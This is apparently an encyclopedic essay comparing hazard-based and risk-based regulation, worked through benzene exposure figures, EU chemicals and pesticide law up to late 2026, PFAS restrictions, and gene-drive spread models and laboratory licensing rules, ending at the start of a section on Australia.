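# Hazard-based and risk-based regulation of technologies whose harms are unlikely but could be unlimited

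## Hazard, risk and what a regulatory trigger does

Hazard-based and risk-based regulation are two ways of deciding when the law should restrict a technology. A hazard-based rule applies because of what a thing can do, for example because a chemical can cause cancer or an engineered gene can spread through a wild species. A risk-based rule applies because of how much harm regulators expect, given how people will use the thing and who will be exposed to it. Toxicologists and lawyers have long argued over the two approaches in chemicals policy. The argument now extends to technologies whose worst outcomes have no known limit. These include gene drives (genetic elements that more than half of offspring inherit, so that they can spread through a wild population) and the most capable artificial intelligence models, which some laws identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

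### One hazard, two risks

A hazard is the capacity of a substance, organism or system to cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. Exposure is how much of the hazard reaches the people or environments it could harm. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, given actual exposure. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) gives an example in its guide *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger can cause serious injury wherever it lives, but a zoo enclosure lowers the risk by keeping visitors away from it. The institute adds that neither "hazard" nor "risk" has a standard definition, and that usage varies between disciplines.

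Benzene is a numerical example of the same point. It is found in petrol, exhaust fumes and cigarette smoke, and it causes leukaemia. The World Health Organization (WHO) does not recommend any level of exposure as safe. Health Canada's *Proposed Residential Indoor Air Quality Guidelines for Benzene* cites the WHO's estimate that breathing one microgram of benzene per cubic metre of air for a lifetime adds about six in a million to a person's chance of leukaemia. The estimate comes from a model in which the added chance rises in proportion to the concentration.

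Canadian outdoor air averaged 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2019. Homes vary a great deal, depending on smoking, stored petrol and attached garages, and in the worst of Health Canada's surveys about one home in twenty exceeded 18.6 micrograms. The two lifetime risks are therefore:

- outdoor air: 0.5 × 6 in a million = 3 in a million
- the worst homes: 18.6 × 6 in a million ≈ 112 in a million

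The hazard is the same in both places because the molecule is the same, but the risk differs by a factor of 37. Multiplying each risk by a number of people gives an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The expected number of extra leukaemia cases is three among a million people who breathed the outdoor air all their lives, and 112 among a million people in homes like the worst ones. Cost-benefit analysis starts from figures like these, puts a money value on the cases a rule would prevent, and compares that value with the rule's cost.

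A hazard trigger is a rule that applies to anything with a listed property, without any estimate of probability or exposure. Because benzene is a carcinogen, such a rule treats it the same way in outdoor air as in homes. A risk-based rule distinguishes between the two by how much benzene people breathe in. Health Canada's proposed limit for long-term exposure is 0.6 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Average outdoor air is just under that limit, while the air in the worst homes has about 30 times as much benzene as the limit allows.

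### Gate, presumption, ban

A finding that something is hazardous has no legal effect until a statute attaches a consequence to it. That consequence can be a gate, which triggers scrutiny; a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the regulated party overturns it with evidence; or a ban, which decides the outcome.

Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived pollutants, a chemical must meet hazard criteria before a committee assesses its risk. A country that wants the treaty to control a chemical must submit the evidence set out in *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, beginning with the chemical's identity and persistence. Reihlen's *Background information on „The EU hazard concept“ and EU approaches towards chemicals* gives the cut-offs. The chemical must have a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. It must accumulate in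 living things, for instance to more than 5,000 times the concentration in the surrounding water. It must also travel far from its source and show signs of toxicity. Meeting these criteria does not require an estimate of how many people will fall ill. The committee takes up that question later in a risk profile, then examines the social and economic effects of possible controls before the member countries decide.

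The best-documented presumption comes from American pesticide law. Under the 1947 Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a manufacturer whose product the government challenged could keep selling it under a "protest registration", and the government had to prove the product unsafe or ineffective. Congress abolished that arrangement in 1964. In 1971, in a case about DDT, a federal court held that once a substantial question of safety arose, the manufacturer had to justify keeping the product on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this a procedure in 1975, called Rebuttable Presumption Against Registration (RPAR). The National Academies' 1980 report *FIFRA and the RPAR Process* describes how it worked. The triggers included acute toxicity, tumours or mutations in tests, and the lack of an antidote. A manufacturer then had 45 days, with a possible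 extension of 60, to rebut the presumption by showing that EPA had wrongly judged the pesticide to meet the criteria, that precautions could make significant harm unlikely, or that the benefits exceeded the risks. A pesticide that failed the toxicity test could therefore still be registered on the basis of evidence about its risk.

The trigger took little work to apply, but the assessment that followed took much more. About 35,000 pesticide formulations awaited review, yet by mid-1979 EPA had begun the procedure fewer than thirty times and finished it seven times. According to EPA's *Special Review Process*, the agency has since reviewed more than 100 pesticides under the renamed procedure, and opening a review does not necessarily mean that a pesticide poses unreasonable risks. EPA's *Key Steps in the Special Review Process* explains that the agency can stop early if the risks turn out to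 be lower than it first believed.

California's Proposition 65 uses a presumption with a much milder consequence. A business that exposes people to a listed chemical must warn them. Voters approved the law by 63 to 37 percent in 1986, according to *Proposition 65 Law and Regulations*, published by OEHHA, the state agency in charge. Under the California Code (2018), a business is exempt if it can show that a lifetime of exposure to a carcinogen at the level in question poses no significant risk, or that a chemical that harms reproduction has no observable effect at 1,000 times the level in question. The business bears the burden of proof in court, but if it cannot meet that burden, it may still sell the product with a warning.

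The usual example of a ban is the European Union's treatment of pesticides that disrupt hormones. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) reports that regulators cannot authorise any use of a pesticide they classify as an endocrine disruptor.

### What the "hazard versus risk" dispute is often about

Many "hazard versus risk" disputes are about which of these consequences should follow from a finding that both sides accept. *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* (2010) makes a typical complaint: classifying a chemical can restrict the products containing it whatever their actual risk, which can keep safe products off the market, push makers towards less safe substitutes and discourage innovation. These are objections to automatic restriction. If classification acted only as a gate, the remaining objection would be the cost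 and delay of an unnecessary review.

Congress and the courts had the same disagreement over American pesticides. According to the National Academies' reading of the legislative history, Congress wanted risks and benefits to carry equal weight in every decision. The courts, however, held that the evidence that opened a review could also support the final conclusion that risks exceeded benefits, and they gave benefits only secondary attention. The trigger for a review therefore came close to deciding its outcome. Congress amended the law in 1975 and 1978 to restore the balance. Even the courts did not rely on hazard alone. In a 1976 case about the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, EPA had to connect tumours in laboratory animals with human exposure. It used evidence of residues in food and data showing breakdown products of the two chemicals in the body fat of more than 90 percent of Americans.

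Doe and colleagues call "hazard versus risk" a false dilemma and blame yes-or-no categories instead. They distinguish schemes that sort chemicals into hazardous and non-hazardous from those that use several bands of severity or potency and those that place each chemical on a continuous scale. The dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies up to a billionfold between carcinogens, yet a yes-or-no list puts them all together. One of the ten authors works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, but the billionfold figure comes from the EU's own guidance, and the objection to crude categories is fair. How much the crudeness matters depends on what the categories are used for, and Doe and colleagues expect the worst conflicts where a binary finding triggers a ban. They also accept that binary lists were understandable in the early days of chemical safety, when nobody had mapped how harm varied with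 dose. A regulator facing a new kind of technology may be in a similar position.

Laws usually combine hazard and risk. Reihlen describes how OSPAR, the convention protecting the north-east Atlantic, selects substances by their hazardous properties and then uses exposure data to rank them for action. EU water law can work in the opposite order. Officials may first use risk assessment to identify substances of wide concern, and those that are also toxic, persistent and liable to accumulate then face a complete phase-out of emissions. The EPA called its pesticide triggers "risk criteria", although most described toxicity. Calling a whole statute "hazard-based" can therefore obscure what each trigger does.

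### Low probability, unbounded severity

Benzene is well suited to risk assessment. Scientists agree on which disease it causes, and the risk estimates come from studies of exposed workers. Health Canada has some doubts about applying results from high workplace concentrations to lower household ones, and the estimates it considers reasonable range from 2.2 to 16 in a million per microgram. A regulator can handle this sevenfold spread by choosing the cautious end, as Health Canada did.

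Risk is much harder to estimate when a technology combines low probability with unbounded severity. "Unbounded" means that the worst case has no known limit, not that the harm would be infinite. Benzene, for example, thins out as it spreads, but an organism that reproduces may not. There is also little or no record of how often the worst case happens, and a short record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a disaster had a 5.8 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of fifty years without one. Fifty years without a disaster is therefore consistent with both a negligible annual risk and one of several percent.

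Severity causes a separate problem, because the expected toll can depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance of happening has an expected toll of a thousandth of a death if it would kill a thousand people, and 8,000 deaths if it would kill eight billion. When a probability distribution has a fat tail, extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average in this way.

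Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. Benzene does not fit that definition, because the outcome is known and estimates of its probability are within a factor of ten of each other. Legal definitions of uncertainty can be much looser. Doe and colleagues cite an EU parliamentary review that refers to impacts that are "likely, but the probabilities are unknown". They object that a reader could take this to mean merely "possible", which would justify precaution almost anywhere. The objection has force because nearly every new product could do some harm.

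Regulators acting under uncertainty can restrict something harmless, a false positive, or fail to restrict something harmful, a false negative. When evidence is missing, the burden of proof largely determines which error follows. Requiring the government to prove harm leads to more approvals and more false negatives, while requiring the maker to prove safety leads to more restrictions and more false positives. False positives can be expensive because they forgo a technology's benefits. The National Academies, for example, cited an estimate that American farmers spent $2.2 billion a year on chemical pest control and gained $8.7 billion in output. Regulators can usually lift a mistaken restriction later, but they may have no chance to correct a false negative if the harm is unbounded.

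### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where "threats of serious or irreversible damage" exist, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to delay "cost-effective" measures against environmental damage.

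Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration states the weak version of the precautionary principle, which is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The threat must still be grave, the measure must be cost-effective, and states need act only "according to their capabilities". An economist committed to cost-benefit analysis could accept all of it. Principle 15 also does not specify how much evidence makes something a threat, or who has to produce it.

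The strong version requires the developer to prove safety first, which answers the second of those questions. The National Academies described it as a "conservative attitude" with two parts. The substantive part is the view that exposing people to certain risks is categorically wrong. The procedural part places the burden of proof on advocates of a new technology and requires change to wait until they have produced the information needed for a rational assessment. A legislature can adopt the procedural part alone, and a developer could then meet the burden with a good risk assessment. Developers cannot literally prove safety, because no set of experiments can exclude every harm. A workable strong rule therefore has to specify how much proof is enough, as California did with its thousandfold margin.

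### Three positions

A regulator can act on hazard, restricting a technology because of what it can do. *Risk before hazard* (Stockholm University, 2018) defended this approach for European chemicals law and warned that a shift towards risk-based regulation could itself be dangerous. A regulator can instead act on estimated risk, restricting a technology only where probability, severity and exposure together justify it. Doe and colleagues tend to favour this second approach wherever the data allow, and quote scientists at the BfR who expected a hazard-based system to be "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent".

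In the remaining position, a hazard triggers an assessment, and the assessment determines the outcome, as under the Stockholm Convention and in EPA's pesticide reviews. This approach is weakest while the assessment is under way. EPA acknowledges that a full review can take many years, and a pesticide already on sale could remain on sale during that time unless the agency separately suspended it. Under deep uncertainty, the assessment may never produce a usable estimate, and the outcome then depends on whether the law lets the technology proceed without one.

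## The case for hazard rules: chemicals law in the European Union

The European Union uses hazard triggers for a few classes of chemical, such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. Depending on the law, these triggers can lead to anything from a duty to inform customers to an outright ban, and companies can sometimes argue for an exception.

### From classification to consequence

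The process starts with the CLP Regulation, the EU's 2008 law on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals. A national authority or a manufacturer proposes a classification, the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives an opinion, and the European Commission enters the result in a list that is binding across the EU. The classes with the heaviest consequences are for substances that are carcinogenic, mutagenic (able to cause heritable genetic damage) or toxic to reproduction, known together as CMR substances. Category 1A is for effects known from human evidence, category 1B for effects presumed mainly from animal tests, and category 2 for suspected effects. The categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not how potent the substance is or how many people come into contact with it.

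CLP itself mostly leads to warning labels, but other laws use its classifications to trigger restrictions. In cosmetics, a ban follows almost automatically. Next in Beauty's *The agreement that rewrites the rules of the game* (2026) explains that the Commission periodically adds newly classified CMR substances to a list of prohibited ingredients. A company can keep using a category 2 substance if the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety finds it safe in cosmetics. For categories 1A and 1B, the company must also show that no suitable alternative exists and that the substance meets food safety rules.

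REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, bars companies from selling category 1A and 1B carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants to the general public, either pure or in mixtures above a set concentration. The limit is usually 0.1 percent for carcinogens and mutagens and 0.3 percent for reproductive toxicants. Benzene is a category 1A carcinogen, but drivers can buy petrol that contains it because REACH exempts motor fuels.

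REACH also has a slower procedure called authorisation. ECHA keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", and the Commission can move a substance from it to a second list. Companies must then stop using the substance by a set date unless they get permission. A company can normally get permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. For CMR substances without a safe threshold and for the most persistent chemicals, REACH instead requires companies to show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

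### Persistence without proof of harm

Annex XIII of REACH defines two groups of persistent chemicals: those that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), and those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). A vPvB substance need not be toxic, so regulators can list one before anyone has shown that it does harm.

| Criterion | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
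| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Toxicity | required | not required |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-life limits. The bioconcentration factor is the substance's concentration in a fish or other aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. A substance meets the toxicity criterion if it affects aquatic life at less than 0.01 milligrams per litre in long-term tests, if it is a category 1A or 1B carcinogen or mutagen, if it is toxic to reproduction in any category, or if repeated exposure to it damages organs.

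The vPvB definition therefore requires no evidence of harm, but it requires stronger evidence of persistence and accumulation. Its figures are close to those of the Stockholm Convention, which also requires signs of toxicity. Since 2023 CLP has had its own classes for PBT and vPvB substances. According to Freyr Solutions' *Advancing PFAS Regulation*, ECHA's committee adopted its first opinion under the vPvB class, on a lubricant additive, in December 2025.

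### Cut-offs for pesticides

The bluntest hazard rules are in the pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009. The EU approves each active ingredient before member states authorise the products that contain it, and Annex II lists properties that rule out approval, including CMR classification in category 1A or 1B, hormone disruption, and PBT or vPvB status. An ingredient that passes these cut-offs still needs a full risk assessment, but a favourable assessment cannot make up for failing one of them.

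Annex II makes an exception for carcinogens, reproductive toxicants and hormone disruptors when human exposure is negligible. Exposure is negligible if the product is used in a closed system, or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and residues in food do not exceed a default limit, generally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Doe and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the hormone-disruptor rule when they describe it as a bar on every use, though few farm sprays could qualify for the exception. The exception does not cover mutagens or PBT or vPvB substances.

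A separate clause, Article 4(7), lets the EU approve an ingredient for up to five years if no other means can contain a serious danger to plant health. The clause excludes category 1A carcinogens and reproductive toxicants, as well as category 1B carcinogens without a safe threshold. The EU can also approve an ingredient that meets only two of the three PBT criteria, but for at most seven years at a time, and national authorities must check whether a safer product could replace it.

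### The generic risk approach

EU officials call the thinking behind these rules the "generic risk approach". *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation*, a 2026 paper by ChemSec, a campaign group that wants more such rules, describes this approach as acting on a substance's intrinsic hazards while treating exposure "in a pre-determined way". The alternative is specific risk assessment, in which regulators estimate exposure for each use and compare it with a safe level.

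The generic approach accounts for exposure by making one assumption for a whole class of uses. Legislators assume that if millions of people buy a kind of product, some of them will absorb what is in it. ChemSec's *Explained* (2025) defends this assumption on the grounds that people misuse products and are exposed to the same chemical from several sources. If five products each deliver 30 percent of a safe daily intake, each one passes its own assessment, but someone who uses all five takes in 150 percent. An assessor can allow for this only by knowing which products people combine, and companies seldom know about any products but their own.

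The Commission, as quoted by ChemSec, has praised the approach as "simpler, generally quicker". Industry groups and many toxicologists object that it bans safe uses. Its defenders rely on four arguments, some much stronger than others.

### No safe dose

Some carcinogens damage DNA directly, and toxicologists generally assume that any dose adds some chance of a tumour, so an assessor has no safe level to compare exposure with. ChemSec argues that hormone disruptors have no safe level either, citing bisphenol A, an ingredient of many plastics. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut that figure about tenfold in 2015 and a further 20,000-fold in 2023, when it concluded that people of all ages were taking in too much.

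For carcinogens such as benzene, the argument that there is no safe dose proves less than its supporters suggest. A substance can have no safe dose and still have a well-estimated risk at each dose. Refusing to accept even a risk of a few in a million is a judgement about how much risk people should bear, and it can be made even when the probability is known. The argument also does not cover every CMR substance. Toxicologists usually accept that reproductive toxicants have thresholds, and *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* notes that scientists disagree considerably about whether all carcinogens lack them. REACH authorisation and the pesticide law's emergency clause take account of thresholds, but the cosmetics ban does not.

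Bisphenol A is a better example, because experts did not know what level of exposure was safe. EFSA changed its view of which effect to count and of the dose at which it begins. Germany's BfR rejected EFSA's 2023 figure and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. The same exposure could therefore be judged safe or unsafe, depending on which agency's limit was used. The case does not show that a hazard rule would have worked much faster, though. ChemSec argues that a generic approach would have justified a ban decades ago, but a hazard rule applies only once a substance has been classified, and the EU did not move bisphenol A into category 1B for reproductive toxicity until 2016.

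### Exposure that builds up

A simple calculation shows why persistence matters even before anyone has found harm. Suppose that industry releases one tonne of a chemical into the environment every year and that a constant fraction of the stock breaks down. The stock eventually levels off at the annual release multiplied by the half-life in years and divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2):

- half-life of 60 days: 1 × 0.164 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.24 tonnes
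- half-life of 50 years: 1 × 50 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 72 tonnes

The amount of the short-lived chemical levels off within about a year. If releases stop, 99 percent of it is gone 400 days later. After ten years of releases, only about nine tonnes of the long-lived chemical have built up, so monitoring at that point would detect about an eighth of the eventual exposure. If scientists then discovered that it was toxic and the EU banned it at once, half of those nine tonnes would still be there fifty years later.

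The risk from a very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) chemical is hard to assess because exposure depends on all past and future releases, including those from uses that nobody has thought of yet. Bioaccumulation adds to the difficulty by concentrating the chemical in animals that other animals and people eat. By the time there is evidence of harm, it may be too late for regulators to act on it. The argument for the vPvB category is that regulators can predict this problem from persistence and bioaccumulation, which laboratories can measure, even when the chemical's toxicity is unknown.

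This argument depends more than the other three on ignorance of probabilities, and it is also the most convincing. It would hold even if assessments were free and quick, because they cannot reveal a toxic effect that toxicologists do not yet know to look for. But persistence is not itself an injury, and some vPvB substances may turn out to be harmless, in which case society will have given up useful products without any benefit. The cut-offs are also arbitrary at the margin, since a half-life of 61 days in sea water is no different in practice from one of 59. Finally, the argument supports strict control of releases more clearly than a ban on every use, since a chemical that stays inside sealed equipment and is then properly destroyed adds little to the amount in the environment.

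### Thousands of substances, a few decisions a year

Specific risk assessment is slow. According to ChemSec, the EU adopted an average of 2.5 restrictions a year under the ordinary REACH procedure between 2011 and 2022, while officials had predicted 11 a year. The pace does not seem to have changed. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission counted 11 restrictions since 2022, or about two and a half a year, and six more in the final stages. The campaign groups ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau judged nearly two thirds of the 22 files in the Commission's programme to be effectively frozen.

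PFAS, the "forever chemicals" found in rainwear, non-stick pans and firefighting foam, show how long it could take to regulate chemicals one at a time. About 10,000 of them exist, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). At 2.5 decisions a year, regulators would need 560 years to get through 1,400 compounds. Manufacturers could meanwhile replace each restricted compound with a similar one.

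This argument depends on assessments being expensive to administer, so it is weaker for a technology with a handful of products than for one with thousands. Part of the delay also has nothing to do with science. EcoPolitic's *European Commission was criticized for its slowness in withdrawing dangerous substances* reports that the EU Ombudsman found the Commission took more than 14 months on average to decide on dangerous chemicals. REACH gives the Commission three months to prepare a draft decision once ECHA's committees have finished. A hazard rule avoids this delay only if the ban is automatic, because the Commission can still delay any ban it has to propose.

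ChemSec cites Commission estimates that using specific assessments as the main way of restricting chemicals would cost authorities and companies €5 to €6.3 billion over 30 years, while restricting CMR substances generically would cost €0.9 billion. The second figure covers only CMR substances, so the ratio between the two does not measure the saving from switching methods. ChemSec itself accepts that extending the generic approach further could raise costs at first.

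ChemSec also says that there is not one example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. This claim excludes mistaken action against harmless chemicals. Such mistakes are also harder to notice, because a needless ban doesn't produce patients who can be counted.

### Who holds the data

Manufacturers know what is in their products, how much they sell and usually who buys it. Ranger (2026) explains in *EU REACH regulation* that REACH therefore makes them collect and register safety data. A company that supplies no data may not sell. Under the restriction procedure, however, the authorities have to show that a risk is unacceptable. A company that doubts the outcome has little reason to help them, since every gap in the data makes their case harder to prove. A hazard trigger reverses that incentive. Once a cosmetic ingredient is on its way to the prohibited list, only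 those with evidence about how people use it can keep it off the list, and they lose the market if they withhold that evidence.

That is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on companies, but not really for regulating by hazard rather than risk. California's warning law also puts the burden on businesses, and it lets them meet it with an exposure estimate. A hazard trigger adds a clear moment at which the burden shifts. The reason for shifting it is mainly administrative, since the maker can usually find the answer more cheaply than the state can. Where the probabilities are unknowable, the maker can't find the answer either, so the burden only determines who loses when there is none.

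The incentive can also backfire, because companies do better to avoid testing if a bad result leads to a ban and a missing result has no consequences. REACH counters this with compulsory tests that become more demanding as tonnage rises, but the tests work only if companies do them properly. A 2026 paper from the Council of the European Union lists poor compliance of registration files among the gaps that a reform of REACH was supposed to close. Makers are also poorly placed to supply some of the data, since they may know their own customers but not how much of a chemical reaches rivers from landfill or how much people absorb from competitors' products.

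### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

The EU has spent the past two years trying to simplify its chemicals rules, and the automatic ban in cosmetics has come through with its trigger intact. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt CMR substances that are dangerous only when people swallow or inhale them, on the ground that cosmetics mostly go on the skin. This was an argument about risk, and a reasonable one for a hand cream, though people do swallow some lipstick and inhale some hairspray. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states rejected it in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*, a press release on the deal. They agreed instead on longer phase-out periods than the old rules allowed, though mostly shorter ones than the Commission wanted:

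| Situation | Stop supplying shops | Off the shelves |
|---|---|---|
| No company defends the substance | 6 months | 12 months |
| EU refuses an exemption on safety grounds | 3 months | 9 months |
| EU refuses an exemption because a suitable alternative exists | 24 months | 36 months |

The last row is the plainest hazard rule of the three. It requires the removal of substances that the experts consider safe for use in cosmetics if alternatives exist (Eunews, 2026). Risk affects only the timetable. The Council called the deadlines "proportional to the underlying risks" in a statement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products*.

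Accounts of the timing conflict. B.T.'s *EU indgår aftale om sundhedsskadelige stoffer i kosmetik* (2026) adds the 12 months to the 18 that already pass between classification and ban, for a total of 30. Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) describes the new periods as replacing the 18 months. The Parliament counts its 6 and 12 months from the date the ban takes effect, which suggests that they are added to the 18. Companies have 12 months to request an exemption according to the Parliament's June release, but three according to Premium Beauty News in October.

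The Parliament adopted the law on 22 October by 477 votes to 59, and ministers approved it on 19 November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), the law is expected to be published before the end of the year and to take effect 20 days later. The same package postpones CLP's revised labelling rules to 2030.

Plans to extend the generic risk approach have fared worse. The EU's 2020 chemicals strategy proposed applying it to all the most harmful substances, which was to be done by revising REACH. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the Parliament on 27 April 2026 that no proposal would follow. Roswall said that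 companies needed legal certainty. The flame-retardant industry group pinfa concluded that the extension was "for now abandoned or postponed". REACH's shortcut for banning substances in consumer products, which skips the opinions of ECHA's committees, therefore still covers only CMR substances. Regulators can now classify a chemical as vPvB under CLP, but they cannot use the shortcut to ban it on that basis.

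The restriction on PFAS is following the ordinary procedure. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed it in January 2023, and it covers the manufacture, sale and use of all non-degradable PFAS as a single group. According to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026), the public consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, after which the five countries added eight sectors to the 14 they had already examined in detail. In March 2026 ECHA's risk committee treated PFAS as having no safe threshold, so any release counts as potentially harmful, according to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026).

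Regulators can thus restrict PFAS as a group because they persist, without a separate toxicity file for each compound, but cost-benefit analysis decides the exceptions. ECHA's socio-economic committee supported continued use where an immediate ban would do more harm than good, its chair, María Ottati, said in a statement published by AIHA (2026). Treating PFAS as one group avoided thousands of separate assessments, but the evaluation still took almost five and a half years from the countries' first notice to the committee's final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Member states will then have to enforce it, but the European Court of Auditors found that a third of them carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions already in force.

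## Gene drives: a hazard decides who needs a licence, an assessment decides the answer

A gene drive can become more common without further releases because the organisms that carry it breed, whereas a very persistent chemical builds up only as fast as industry releases it. Several governments have responded with laboratory rules that combine hazard and risk. Under these rules, the presence of a drive is enough to require a licence or strict containment, and a case-by-case assessment then determines how the work may proceed.

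### How a drive spreads

Animals and plants that reproduce sexually carry two copies of most genes and pass one of them, at random, to each offspring. If an engineer alters one copy, about half the offspring inherit the change. A gene drive copies itself, so more than half inherit it. In the usual design, which uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at a target sequence. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which leaves it with two copies of the drive. The cell also copies any gene attached to the drive, known as the payload.

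The simplest model assumes a large population that mates at random. Let p be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population. Let c be the conversion rate, the proportion of cases in which the copying works. Animals with two copies of the drive make up p² of the population and pass it to all their offspring. Animals with one copy make up 2p(1 − p) and pass it to (1 + c)/2 of their offspring, where an ordinary gene would reach half. The frequency in the next generation is therefore:

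p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + c)/2 = p + c·p(1 − p)

When c is zero, the frequency does not change. The table compares that case with a drive that copies itself 90 percent of the time.

| Generation | Ordinary gene, starting at 0.1% | Drive, starting at 0.1% | Drive, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 45% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 68% | 11% |
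| 14 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 54% |

The drive that starts at 0.1 percent passes 50 percent in generation 11. A release one tenth the size takes only three generations longer, because a rare drive multiplies by about 1.9 in every generation, whatever the size of the release. Eleven generations take less than a year in an insect that breeds monthly, but 220 years in an animal with a generation time of 20 years. In *Gene drives*, a policy report for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, Westra, van der Vlugt and colleagues (2016) therefore expected researchers to work mainly with yeast, insects, nematode worms and mice. A drive gains no advantage in bacteria or viruses, which do not reproduce sexually.

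The model leaves out fitness costs and resistance, either of which can slow or stop a real drive. If carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring than other animals, a rare drive multiplies by (1 + c)(1 − s) per generation. With c at 0.9 it still spreads unless the fitness cost exceeds about 47 percent, whereas natural selection would gradually remove an ordinary gene with a much smaller cost. Resistance arises when a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and leaves an altered target that the drive can no longer cut. Westra and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody had yet demonstrated stable inheritance of a drive over the long term, and that mutations might disable one, but they thought that a change to a wild population would probably be permanent. Regulators therefore can't rely on a drive failing early, although it may well do so.

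### What is left of the exposure estimate

Exposure estimates for chemicals start from the amount released. Halving benzene emissions, for example, roughly halves the benzene people breathe in. But halving the number of gene-drive insects released delays the drive's spread by about one generation and, in the simple model, does not change how many insects eventually carry it. The size of the release is therefore of little use for estimating eventual exposure.

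The size of a release still affects whether the drive establishes itself, because a handful of escaped insects may die before they breed or find no mates. The model leaves out this element of chance. The expected harm from a laboratory accident is roughly the probability that a drive escapes and establishes itself, multiplied by the harm from altering the whole interbreeding population. Double doors and sealed cages reduce the probability but not the severity of the harm, which depends on what the altered gene does and what else in the ecosystem relies on that species. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to undo the first, but Westra and colleagues warned that this would still leave the genetic machinery in the wild population.

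### Rules written for germs

Gene drives fitted badly into the existing laboratory rules. European law on contained use, meaning work in closed facilities, sorts genetically modified microorganisms by how likely they are to cause disease, and the Dutch rules for insects, plants and mice worked in much the same way. A fruit fly with a gene drive doesn't cause disease, so a Dutch laboratory could place it in the lowest class, where notifying the authorities was enough and some work did not require even that. Westra and colleagues also warned that researchers could create a drive by accident, since ordinary gene editing uses the same two components, which may occasionally insert themselves into the organism's genome together if they are on the same piece of DNA.

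RIVM advised the Dutch government to require authorisation for all gene-drive work in laboratories, although no Dutch laboratory was known to be doing such work at the time. Under the proposal, officials would approve an experiment only if an assessment showed that the risk was negligible, and would refuse it if they had too little information to assess the risk. This standard is demanding, but it is more practical for a laboratory than it sounds, because the main question is whether the cages will contain the organisms.

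Other countries attach different consequences to the presence of a drive:

| Country | What a gene drive triggers | What assessment can change |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Safety level 3 out of 4 by default, for plants and animals | The level, up or down |
| Australia | A licence from the national regulator | The conditions of the licence, including containment |
| United States | A minimum containment level under National Institutes of Health guidelines | Precautions above the minimum |

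The German rule took effect in March 2021. Beech and Fuchs explain in *Importance of risk assessment for laboratory studies on gene drives* that a laboratory needs approval from its state authority before it starts, and that the authority must first consult the country's Central Commission for Biosafety. Level 3 containment is thus a default that can be overturned. In the United Kingdom, assessment comes first. A registered centre whose own assessment puts a modified animal at containment level 1 can begin without notifying the authorities, although inspectors can check the work later. For higher classes, it must notify them in advance.

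The British order saves time when researchers classify their work correctly. But a laboratory that underestimates the risk will also wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to tell anyone outside about the experiment beforehand. A rule based on whether a drive is present leaves less room for that kind of error, because the presence of a drive is much easier to verify than a risk estimate.

### Australia's reasons

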